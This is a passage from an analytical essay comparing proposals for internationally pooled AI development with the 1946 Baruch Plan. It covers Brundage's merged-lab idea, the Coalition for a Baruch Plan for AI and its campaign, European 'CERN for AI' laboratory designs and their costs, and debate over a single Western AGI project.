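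Brundage suggested that companies join gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on. Companies could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed. Both methods help overcome the fear of going first. They suit computing power better than technical secrets, because if the deal collapses, a company can take back its computers but not the secrets it has shared. The third step depends on sharing those secrets.

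Companies might join a joint project because they prefer it to being regulated out of existence or nationalised by governments alarmed at reckless development. Chip makers and builders would find customers, and some executives might think joining was right. Countries might join for access to advanced AI, influence over how it develops, and less need to spend money on a military contest. Merging competitors could break antitrust law, so Brundage thought governments would probably have to give special permission.

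He hoped that every country would eventually join. The United States would lead, with early help from its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and preferably the European Union. Unlike Belfield, he thought the coalition could not put off the question of China for long. He saw a serious possibility that both the United States and China would take part if the first step was open enough.

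Under Brundage's plan, a competing frontier project might be illegal or merely frowned upon, depending on how many countries had joined. Until enough had joined, members would watch outsiders through ordinary espionage and try to stay ahead with more computing power and talent. Less capable AI would remain outside the project. This makes his plan easier to start than MAGIC, but the project may have to race to keep the lead that was supposed to let it take its time.

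Control would be spread more widely than the technology. The most important decisions would need the consent of more members, much as American states have to ratify a change to the constitution. Brundage foresaw that a country with a secret programme might vote to delay the joint one while it caught up, so he suggested giving some decisions to people chosen at random. He left the ownership and sale of the models to others. This is a large gap because the plan depends on the consent of companies, which would want to know what they were getting in exchange for their most valuable secrets. He also excluded military AI from the project, then wondered whether to let it back in.

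### How these designs compare with the 1946 Authority

| Feature of the 1946 Authority | O'Keefe | Belfield | Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nations and citizens lose the right to do dangerous work | Dropped; members regulate it | Dropped; others lack the newest chips | Left open |
| An international body owns and runs that work | Dropped | Partly kept, under American direction | Kept, once the laboratories have merged |
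| It controls the raw material from the mine onwards | Weakened to export controls | Weakened to export controls and first claim on new chips | Weakened to secure, traceable chips |
| Safe work stays in national and private hands, under licence | Kept, mostly without licences | Kept; licensed bodies may also hold the project's models | Kept, outside the project |
| It does its own research, including dangerous research | Absent | Kept, as its main job | Kept, as its main job |
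| Plants and stockpiles are spread among countries | Absent | Dropped in favour of American sites | Possible, but not required |
| The leading state hands over knowledge and plants in stages | Absent | Dropped | Changed; all members contribute in growing instalments |

Belfield never mentions the 1946 plan, though his central facility is closer to it than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he cites. Brundage calls his own proposal a lot like the Baruch Plan because it would consolidate the development of a critical technology, and he says it might fail in the same way. His proposal would cover only the most capable AI, while the Baruch Plan, as he understood it, would have had an international body control or inspect all nuclear fission.

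He thought AI might turn out better than nuclear technology because of its civilian start. Nuclear technology began in a military programme, while AI began in private companies, which have different habits and interests. Zaidi and Dafoe had counted private ownership as a difficulty. Both views could be right, since companies may be less suspicious of foreigners than armies are and still refuse to give up their main business.

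The other reason is that the most advanced chips depend on machines that only ASML makes, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons on a small budget. For now this is the stronger argument, though uranium also looked scarce in 1946. Brundage expected China to come close to making its own advanced chips within several years. A coalition that wants to trade chips for inspection would have to make the deal before then.

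## 2023–2026: Campaigns for a "Baruch Plan for AI"

Brundage mentioned only in passing that his merged project looked a lot like the Baruch Plan. Other writers have made that comparison their main argument, and since 2024 a small coalition of nonprofits has used the plan's name to campaign for an AI treaty.

### Essays that invoke 1946

In May 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a columnist at The Economist that countries needed to coordinate to stop harmful AI from spreading, and compared this with the Baruch Plan. The column, *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape*, was suspicious of such calls. According to its subheading, the companies want to hold back open-source competitors.

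ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's organisation, made a fuller case in *Cold War to Code War*. The essay recounts occasions when the world came close to nuclear war, then presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative. These near misses are good evidence that deterrence was dangerous, but not that the plan was a real option, since Stalin had already committed himself to a bomb.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor is more hopeful about that, arguing that the Baruch Plan "wasn't hopelessly far from working" and that the world is now further from a cold war than it was in the late 1940s. The blogger also asks how much anyone would gain by cheating on an AI deal, since losing the race is not so bad if the winners become trillionaires and the group in third place become billionaires. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the 1940s much more closely, doubted that better policymaking could have saved the plan.

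In June 2026, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* retold the story of the 1946 plan as a parallel to a pause in AI development. A pause is a much smaller request, because it needs no international body to take over the work and a government can end it at any time.

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist and entrepreneur, called for an AI equivalent of the entire Baruch Plan. He wrote *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, Only a “Baruch Plan for AI” Can Save Us* in June 2024, just after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had founded a company to build superintelligence safely. Guerreschi had hoped Sutskever would do something else, and treated the new company as a warning about how fast the race to superintelligence was moving.

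In a fundraising appeal in early 2026, Guerreschi listed five prominent people who, he said, had called for or endorsed the Baruch model. He described this as a consensus, which overstates their support. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested the model in a podcast in December 2023, and Yoshua Bengio called it "an important avenue to explore" in July 2024. But Clark only drew an analogy, and Guerreschi says only that Ian Hogarth and Nick Bostrom "referenced" the plan. Bostrom's paragraph in *Superintelligence* was about what the United States might have done with its nuclear monopoly.

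### From Geneva to the coalition

Guerreschi's campaign grew out of the Trustless Computing Association, a Swiss nonprofit he founded in 2014 to work on secure communications. In April 2024 the association published its *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, which asked a group of states to start writing a treaty. The call argued that a few powerful countries and their security agencies could not contain AI the way they had contained nuclear weapons, because AI spreads more easily. The signatories included Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister, and Richard Falk, an emeritus professor at Princeton.

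In July Guerreschi's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* introduced a coalition to pursue the same project under a more memorable name. The coalition would begin with nongovernmental organisations and then add states. It launched on 18 December 2024. Its members include the World Federalist Movement, which has promoted world government since 1947, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. PauseAI's *CBPAI*, a notice to its volunteers, confirms that it joined. By late 2026 the coalition had ten member organisations, all nongovernmental.

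It proposes a new intergovernmental organisation with three parts. An AI Safety Agency would set and enforce standards, a Global Public Benefit AI Lab would build safe AI, and an IT Security Agency would provide secure systems for governing the other two.

### How the laboratory would pay for itself

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a prospectus from mid-2024, describes a consortium of states and AI companies, with the states in charge. The lab would need at least $15 billion to start. Most of this would come through project finance, in which investors fund a project, such as a dam, against its expected income. Governments and companies would sign contracts in advance to license the lab's technology, which would reassure the sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private investors funding it.

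Private investors would get non-voting shares, to limit their influence. But the prospectus also seeks between $50,000 and $300,000 from early investors and promises them "decision-making influence", without explaining how this is compatible with that limit.

The $15 billion would soon be too little. The prospectus forecasts that the cost of training leading models will rise steeply, so the laboratory's funding would have to grow five- to tenfold each year unless someone found much more efficient methods. At fivefold growth, $15 billion becomes $75 billion after one year, $375 billion after two and almost $1.9 trillion after three. The prospectus also projects that the laboratory will be financially independent within three to four years, but no plausible licensing income would cover such sums. A few months after the prospectus, the coalition was asking for a laboratory with "several hundred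 billion dollars".

AI companies would contribute staff, expertise and part of their intellectual property. In return they would receive a share of the revenue, secured by the advance contracts, and permanent access to the laboratory's best models and infrastructure. They could keep developing their own models and selling their own products within safety limits. The prospectus says that the terms should raise the companies' market value, since American executives have to answer to shareholders. The first seven states and companies to join would get larger financial benefits and more say in decisions for a limited time.

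This is a more concrete offer than Brundage made to the companies, but it suits companies that are behind better than those in the lead. A company with the best model would give its secrets to a consortium that included its competitors, in exchange for a share of the income from a laboratory that did not yet exist.

The laboratory would aim for "leadership or co-leadership" in AI that people can control. It would not begin with a monopoly, and the wider organisation would ban only unsafe systems. If the United States, China or some later consortium had its own project, the laboratory would be open to merging with it into a single global laboratory. The plan could therefore lead to an exclusive project but does not require one.

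The laboratory would also earn money by certifying that AI systems comply with the rules. It would then have a commercial interest in the safety judgements of the organisation it belongs to, and some of the systems would presumably come from its rivals or partners. O'Keefe's worry about governments regulating their own projects applies here too.

The laboratory would publish most of its source code but withhold dangerous components, such as the weights of powerful models. Selected experts from member states would review the withheld components under rules like those for a parliamentary intelligence committee.

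The prospectus describes a "superintelligence option" near the end. After wide consultation, the new organisation might one day relax its rules against losing control of AI, or even release a superintelligence on purpose, if safety research had advanced or someone else was about to release something worse. By 2026 Guerreschi was describing a good treaty as one that reliably prevents superintelligence, a large change in the campaign's aim.

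The prospectus reports talks with the UN missions of four African and South American states and with three of the five leading AI companies. It does not name the states or the companies, so outsiders cannot check how serious their interest was.

### A constituent assembly in place of a summit

Guerreschi blames the failure of the 1946 plan on the Security Council veto. As an alternative, *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (Guerreschi, 2024) proposed copying the way the American states wrote their constitution. In 1786 two states brought three more to a convention at Annapolis. That meeting led to a constitution that nine states, and eventually all thirteen, ratified.

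For AI the process would run as follows:

1. As few as seven states from different parts of the world agree on the mandate of a constituent assembly, meaning a body elected to write a founding treaty, and on the rules for electing it.
2. They invite every other state. The United States and China may join only together, presumably so that neither can take over the process before the other arrives.
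3. The assembly debates for a fixed period and decides by majority. Richer, more populous and more powerful states have more votes for a set number of years, while poorer countries catch up in literacy and internet access.
4. The great powers' approval comes at the end, when there is a finished text for them to accept or refuse.

The method has advantages over a summit that can only issue unanimous declarations. A deadline and a draft would put pressure on hesitant governments, and smaller states could act without waiting for Washington and Beijing. But Guerreschi blames the veto too much for the failure in 1946. The 1946 plan won a majority in the UN commission but not the support of the Soviet Union, which could stay outside and keep building a bomb under any voting rule.

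The same is true of his other precedent, the International Criminal Court. He points out that a coalition started by the World Federalist Movement and Trinidad and Tobago grew to 1,600 organisations and led to a treaty with 124 member states. The United States, China and Russia are not among them. A court can do useful work without those countries, but a ban on dangerous AI cannot succeed if the two leading developers ignore it. Guerreschi accepts that their participation may be essential, but he sees it as the goal of the process rather than its starting point.

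In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (January 2025), Guerreschi adjusted the method for "geopolitical realism" by giving the United States, China and other powerful states more weight in the assembly and a larger share of the benefits. He still warned against leaving the treaty to the two superpowers. He wrote that nobody else could judge their progress until they published a text, and that other states would refuse to obey strict bans they had not helped to write.

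### What the coalition keeps from 1946

The coalition uses Baruch's name, but its plan resembles the 1946 Authority less than MAGIC does. The last two rows of the table list what Baruch himself added.

| 1946 | Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI |
|---|---|
| Nations and citizens lose the right to do dangerous work | Partly kept; a ban on unsafe AI, and by 2026 on superintelligence |
| An international body owns and runs that work | Weakened; the laboratory would have competitors, at least at first |
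| It controls the raw material from the mine onwards | Dropped; the laboratory would only try to secure chips for itself |
| Safe work stays in national and private hands, under licence | Kept, with companies also free to build base models within limits |
| It does its own research, including dangerous research | Kept |
| Plants and stockpiles are spread among countries | Left open |
| The leading state hands over knowledge and plants in stages | Changed; companies contribute some of their property for a share of revenue |
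| Baruch: swift and certain penalties | Kept in principle; the safety agency would enforce the rules |
| Baruch: no veto to protect a violator | Changed; no veto over the writing of the treaty |

Guerreschi's plan would ban unsafe AI but let companies keep building their own large models, so an inspector would have to decide whether each model was safe. The 1946 consultants wanted a single owner to avoid relying on such judgements.

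The difference in the last row is subtler. Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment once a treaty was in force, but the Soviet Union would still have had to sign the treaty first. Guerreschi wants to remove the veto while the treaty is being written.

He blurred some of this history in June 2024, when he told his audience that national programmes, public or private, would have built the nuclear facilities under the Authority's licence and control. Baruch's wording allows that reading, but the consultants' wording does not.

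### The "Deal of the Century"

During 2025 the coalition gave up on gathering small states first and turned to a new campaign, the "Deal of the Century", which aims to persuade Donald Trump to lead an AI treaty jointly with Xi Jinping. Guerreschi's *Persuading Trump of a proper US-China-led AI treaty* (2026) argues that a treaty signed by 100 countries would achieve nothing without Trump and Xi, and that Trump is the obstacle because Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. Guerreschi writes that everything is in the hands of these two men, though a year earlier he had warned against relying on them.

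The phrase "Baruch Plan for AI" was already in use. In July 2025, RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* urged Trump to prevent a race with China to superintelligence, citing his record as a negotiator. In 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* asked him to raise a strong AI agreement when Xi visited Washington.

Guerreschi's distinctive idea is to reach Trump through about a dozen people he might listen to, among them J.D. Vance, Steve Bannon, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Pope Leo XIV. A 356-page "Strategic Memo" profiles their interests, beliefs and predictions about AI, and suggests how to approach each. The pitch appeals to Trump's vanity as well as his interest in his own safety. He was born on 14 June 1946, the day Baruch addressed the UN commission, and the campaign invites him to finish what Truman started.

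Almost everything known about the results of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI comes from its regular updates for donors. In October 2025 Guerreschi toured Silicon Valley and Washington. The coalition counts more than 85 contacts, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 85 are "contacts" in the update but "meetings" in a reply to a critic, and the figure for people in national security is 18 in one place and 12 in another, if intelligence officials are included. The letters Guerreschi delivered by hand went to company staff, not to the addressees.

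The coalition then planned a second tour and a push before Trump's first summit of 2026 with Xi, which it expected in April. It also planned a symposium in Rome, hoping the Vatican would lend moral authority to a treaty. The draft programme, *The ASI Race* (2026), gives a tentative date of 18 June and a venue, the Palazzo Falletti. As of 11 March the partner organisation was still "to be confirmed", and the draft scheduled the follow-up sessions for 4 and 5 June, two weeks before the symposium. The symposium probably did not take place, since the coalition's update from about the beginning of June does not list it among its next steps and the one from about October does not mention it.

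On 12 May the coalition published an open letter to Trump. He arrived in China the next day, and he and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments, as AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reported. The coalition does not claim credit for this, and the timing makes it very unlikely that the letter had any effect.

In September the coalition held a round table in Washington, then replaced the planned series with private consultations on what a treaty should contain. It now claims "working channels" to four of twelve "power brokers", whom it does not name in the update. By December 2026 there was no treaty and, as far as the coalition's updates show, none of the people in the memo had publicly taken up the plan at its request.

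### Money and volunteers

Donors have given the campaign a little support. Around the time of the launch, Guerreschi posted a request titled *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* on the donation site Manifund, seeking enough to pay one full-time person and about $400 a month for digital services. It raised nothing and drew no comments. That January, he asked for criticism in an introductory post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, but that drew no comments either.

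The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, gave $60,000 in February 2025. That October, Ryan Kidd gave $10,000 through a second Manifund page. A Manifund staff member asked Kidd to explain the choice, and he promised to do so the next day. A year later, Guerreschi was still asking for the explanation, which he thought would be the most useful thing on the page. Around June 2026, Guerreschi announced another $45,000 from the fund, less than he needed for the Washington event.

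These sums are small compared with what the coalition wanted. It asked for at least $100,000 by the end of February 2026 to hire two or three people, and by October it was looking for $30,000 to get through the next 90 days. It also depends heavily on Guerreschi, who accounts for 750 of the roughly 1,800 volunteer hours in the Manifund request.

### Objections and replies

Some readers on LessWrong thought Trump was the wrong person for the campaign to try to persuade. One argued that people who want faster AI development pay for Trump's AI policy, and that because he has rejected treaties before, he will probably reject more. The coalition had published a list of reasons he might change his mind, including that his low approval ratings meant he needed a big success. The reader compared this to betting on a gambler because he is deep in debt. Guerreschi replied that money is not Trump's only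 motive and that trusted advisers might persuade him, even if for a bad reason such as vanity. He added that if Trump left office, Vance would take over, and the plan would suit Vance better.

The reader's argument is stronger, because a president with low ratings may want a success without wanting this particular one. But the reader proposed removing Trump from office instead, and Guerreschi was right that this was no easier.

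Another reader, Malcolm, liked the idea enough to plan a donation but worried that the campaigners were "odd and not-well-connected". Guerreschi answered that he had grown up among wealthy people, had come second in a national golf championship in Italy, and knew people in Palm Beach and at the Vatican. He also cited the October tour. His meetings with policy staff show that he can get access, but so far he has offered no public example of changing anyone's mind.

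A more general doubt is whether governments will attempt anything so ambitious before a disaster. Guerreschi answers that Hiroshima mattered less in 1946 than the scientists' forecasts of much worse weapons. He says that by 1951 bombs were 3,000 times as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody tested one that large until 1961. The scientists were right that weapons would become much more destructive, but the governments they were addressing had already seen two cities destroyed.

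Foreign policy specialists have mostly asked for less than the coalition. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted the two governments to exchange technical practices and avoid anything like arms control. The Center for American Progress urged them to discuss loss of control, but wrote in September that nobody should expect a treaty from that month's talks. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. None of them was writing about the coalition. Guerreschi could reply that modest talks will not stop a race to superintelligence, and he is right if such systems are as close as he believes, but the larger treaty would be no easier to get.

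## 2024–2026: "CERN for AI" laboratories without a monopoly

Rufo Guerreschi's coalition wanted a treaty that would bind the whole world. Over the same years, officials and think tanks in Brussels discussed a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded laboratory that would build advanced AI in competition with American and Chinese companies. The laboratory would be easier to start than a global treaty and would place no new restrictions on anyone outside it.

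By then people used "CERN for AI" to describe several kinds of institution. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects that used the label. Some people meant a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, and others an international institute for testing the safety of models. Some mainly wanted more computing power for Europe. Others wanted a joint project to build frontier models, as Brundage did when he proposed merging the leading laboratories.

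GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, organised a debate on the different meanings of "CERN for AI". The speakers included Gary Marcus, who had raised the idea in the same city in 2017. The debate still covered basic questions, such as whether to pool resources for frontier training, useful applications or safety research, and whether to create one site, a network or a shared fund.

### A pledge from Brussels

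In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". She did not specify a design, and two very different ones were available.

The Commission's scientific advisers had proposed the more modest one that March, calling it "CERN for AI in Science", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. They wanted a distributed institute to help scientists use AI in their research.

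The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank then called the International Centre for Future Generations, thought this too narrow. Its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* called for an institute that could produce world-leading models, and suggested that such models could win the EU a multi-trillion-euro share of the market. At the time, the best European model ranked 11th on a popular leaderboard where users compare models.

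### A €30 billion laboratory

The think tank's full plan, *CERN for AI: The EU's Seat at the Table* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, September 2024), began with Europe's shortage of hardware. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, most of them from an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

Their laboratory would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips. They expected this to put it level with the leading companies by 2026. They estimated the cost over three years as follows:

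| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

(At the electricity price and usage they assume, energy would cost only about €0.9 billion, but this barely changes the total.)

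Juijn and colleagues proposed putting the hardware in one to five computing campuses, in places with plenty of space and reliable power. They advised against giving every country a share, which politicians would want, because chips have to exchange data at high speed during a large training run and long distances slow them down. The project's researchers would work together at a single hub, in a city where people want to live.

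They thought that even one campus with 40,000 superchips could train models as large as those the leading companies were then developing. That estimate has held up fairly well, since Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If a GB200 performs about 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, five times as many as an H100, one campus could do 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. But a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving its users, so being able to train one such model is not enough to keep up.

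Juijn and colleagues wanted the European laboratory to run three to ten research programmes on neglected ways to make AI trustworthy, rather than copy the American companies, which had years of unpublished experience with their own methods. One programme might look for mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits, and another might build systems that imitate human reasoning. MAGIC's designers favoured similar research, but they would have stopped building if they could not prove a system safe. The European laboratory could train conventional large models while its own research continued, partly for their economic value.

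Its security would also be lighter than Brundage wanted for his merged project. Most of the research would be open, and the sensitive part would be protected at level three or four on RAND's five-level scale. Level four should stop most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, but not the ones they treat as a top priority. Juijn and colleagues expected the project to move to level five if the models became valuable enough.

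### Who would run it

In *Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, largely the same team worked out how to organise the laboratory. They borrowed from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created a forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives its programme directors money and unusual freedom. A director at the new laboratory would spend three months refining a plan and defending it to the leadership and outside experts, then run the programme for five to seven years.

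Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the open research, while in-house teams handled sensitive work and the largest models. Many countries would therefore get some of the money, though only one could host the main hub. At least a quarter of the spending on compute and staff would go to basic research on reliability, because the team behind the proposal expected managers to drift towards quick results otherwise.

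Member governments would have ultimate control through a board of political representatives. Companies could advise but not vote. The team preferred politicians to scientists on this board because they expected governments to influence the laboratory anyway and thought it better for them to do so openly. One independent expert board would monitor whether the laboratory kept to its mission, and another would advise on building and releasing larger models. The laboratory's leaders would make day-to-day decisions.

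The founding members would be EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive work. A member that shared technology without permission could lose its vote or its access, and in serious cases the others could expel it.

The laboratory would publish its models as long as this seemed safe. It would license riskier models to approved companies and give them the weights. If a model was too dangerous even for that, the laboratory would keep the weights and let customers use the model remotely.

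To find a suitable legal form, the Centre commissioned The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, to compare six existing institutions. The Good Lobby recommended a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can combine public and private money for research, set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. A separate treaty would take much longer. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from the speech that proposed CERN in December 1949 to the last ratification.

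EuroHPC started quickly but grew slowly. In 2023 it recruited only 21 people, bringing its staff to 36, partly because its hiring rules were restrictive. The new laboratory would need 3,000 people, many of whom could earn more at an American company.

### What the Commission did

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a partnership in which researchers and companies would develop advanced AI. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reported that she called it "akin to" CERN. Nebojša Nakićenović, deputy chair of the Commission's scientific advisers, welcomed the idea as consistent with the advisers' plan for a distributed institute. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* had already contrasted that plan with the centralised laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations wanted.

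The Commission's later choices were closer to the advisers' design. RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is a virtual institute that coordinates AI resources for scientists. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* had called for more ambition, arguing that scientists were slow to adopt AI partly because Europe lacked trustworthy AI of its own. A separate Frontier AI Initiative aims to bring European companies and researchers together to build advanced models.

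The largest sums are for big computing centres called "gigafactories". In 2025 the plan was for five by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. At a meeting of EU leaders on AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven, at a cost of about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). That is almost exactly what the Centre wanted to spend on its laboratory. The money would buy plenty of chips, but a computing centre does not include a research programme or 3,000 people to carry it out.

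Some advocates of a joint laboratory think the Commission has misused the CERN name. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model. It cites Cairne, the research network formerly called CLAIRE, whose list of reasons for CERN's success includes a founding treaty between governments (for legitimacy and stable funding), independence from industry and from the Commission, purely public funding, and a council with one scientific and one political delegate from each country.

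The Centre's own design would fail most of these tests too. Its laboratory would be an EU body with some private funding and a board of politicians. Cairne wanted to protect science from outside interests, whereas the Centre wanted to catch up with American companies, which takes speed and a lot of money.

### The "bridge powers"

The idea spread beyond Europe in November 2025, when *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposed a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have their own researchers, data and computing power but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. Its 29 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and people from institutions in Europe, Canada and South Korea.

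They argue that these countries otherwise have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier could copy their data, withhold its best models or cut them off. If they avoid those systems, they could fall behind economically and militarily. A partnership would give them models that nobody could take away, and more influence over international rules for AI, which the United States or China might otherwise write alone.

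Free models that anyone can download are a partial alternative to closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag behind the best closed models at about three months in some places and more than six in others. They also expect security agencies to block the release of the most powerful free models.

Their case that a partnership could reach the frontier starts with cost. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries can share the bill. They projected these costs for the most expensive projects:

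| | 2025 | 2028 | Assumed growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $6.6 billion | 2.4× |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $20.6 billion | 1.9× |

A group of rich countries could afford this. But the projections cover one training run and one cluster, and a leading company may pay for several of each in a year. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' three-year budget averages about 4% of that per year.

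The partners would also start far behind in hardware. Abecassis and colleagues count computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. The count probably omits a lot, since a year earlier Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million AI chips. If the proportions are right, the rest of the G7 had about 7% as much as the United States. Abecassis and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral, a French one, came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. They propose looking for similar savings in new methods and concentrating on reliable systems for industries that do not yet trust AI.

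Their figure for talent is less convincing. They write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, taken from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning", come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The total includes anyone born elsewhere who has since moved to California, so it counts people the partnership might try to recruit, but we can't tell from it how many would come. Citations are also a poor guide to who knows how to train a frontier model, because companies keep much of that knowledge secret.

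The partnership's largest weakness is its supply of chips. Abecassis and colleagues accept that it would depend on American chips unless its members also invested in their own. The American government could block exports if it wanted to stop a new competitor. Under Haydn Belfield's plan, the newest chips would go first to an American-led partnership.

Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN and Airbus as precedents, and Airbus is the better fit. European governments backed it so that their companies could compete with Boeing, without expecting Boeing to stop making aircraft.

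### Would another laboratory make AI safer?

Some people who want international limits on AI regard these laboratories as a distraction. They argue that a new laboratory without a pause elsewhere would add a competitor to the race and slow nobody down, and that it would probably be two or three generations behind. They see enforcement as the main obstacle to safety, because more research will not make a reckless company stop. They want governments to agree on red lines, meaning things no developer may do, and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance. They would accept a merger of the leading companies during a pause, but doubt that the companies' heads would agree to it.

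Advocates of the laboratories reply that a partnership can be useful without leading the field. Abecassis and colleagues expect even a near-frontier laboratory to strengthen its members' negotiating position and to push companies to behave more responsibly as they compete for researchers. If it fell short, its members would still have the data centres, datasets and trained staff. Juijn and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliable, and that Europe cannot count on regulation alone to solve a scientific problem.

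That last point is a good answer to the critics. An inspector can only enforce a safety standard that somebody knows how to meet, which was the difficulty with Miotti's demand for proof of safety. But the point is a stronger argument for a safety research laboratory, like the one Lewis Ho and his co-authors described in 2023, than for one that sells models and tries to keep up with the frontier.

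The critics' case is incomplete, because a laboratory two or three generations behind would put little pressure on the leaders. It would waste money without making the race much worse. The race would intensify only if the laboratory caught up, which is the goal of the bridge-power proposal. The proposal lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits, and a third group with frontier models would be one more party that any treaty had to satisfy. The partnership makes sense as protection against dependence on the United States or China, but the case for it as a safety measure is much weaker, because it would have no power over anyone else's work.

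### What disappears without the monopoly

Neither the Centre's blueprint nor the bridge-power proposal mentions the 1946 plan, and little of that plan is left in them:

| Feature of the 1946 Authority | Centre for Future Generations | Bridge powers |
|---|---|---|
| Nations and citizens lose the right to do dangerous work | Dropped | Dropped |
| An international body owns and runs that work | Only in its own laboratory | Only in its own facilities |
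| It controls the raw material from the mine onwards | Dropped; it buys chips like any other customer | Dropped; it buys or rents computing power |
| Safe work stays in national and private hands, under licence | Outsiders may do dangerous work too, and need no licence from the laboratory | The same |
| It does its own research, including dangerous research | Kept | Kept |
| Plants and stockpiles are spread among countries | Possible, with up to five campuses | Partly kept, with a few core facilities |
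| The leading state hands over knowledge and plants in stages | Absent; the United States is not a founding member | Absent; the United States is not a member |

Only the fifth feature survives intact. Without the first, a large training run elsewhere is no longer a "red light", and the laboratory has no more right than any other developer to ask what the run is for. Spreading out the sites also loses its original purpose of protecting against seizure, because anyone who seized a European campus would still face American and Chinese companies with models at least as good.

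Dropping the monopoly makes theft less dangerous than it would be under MAGIC. It also lets a group of countries start without the consent of the United States or China, which is the main practical attraction of these plans.

CERN did not need a monopoly, because a particle physics laboratory that had no reactors and made no bomb material would have counted as safe under the distinction that the consultants drew in 1946. By Seifert's account, American officials supported CERN partly because a large physics laboratory without reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe, but he describes his history as a patchwork of inferences, so this motive is uncertain. A laboratory that trains frontier models, by contrast, would do the kind of work that MAGIC would ban everywhere else.

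## 2024–2025: The dispute over having a single AGI project

The European laboratories would have left every other developer free to carry on. In the United States, some people wanted to concentrate the work instead. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the recommendation as one of several calls to win a race with China. Other researchers asked whether one project would be safer than several, whoever ran it.

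### One Western project or several

The most detailed comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson examine how combining all Western AGI development into one project working closely with the US government would affect racing, information security and concentration of power.

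A merger would end the race between Western companies, but they think this might matter less than it seems, because regulation could restrain separate companies and teams inside a single project could still race each other. Competition also has some good effects on safety, since it leads companies to examine their competitors' models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell systems that customers can rely on.

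A single Western project could ease the race with China or make it worse. A project with all the West's computing power might pull far ahead, and a country with a long lead can slow down when the work becomes dangerous without being overtaken. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could slow the American project. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

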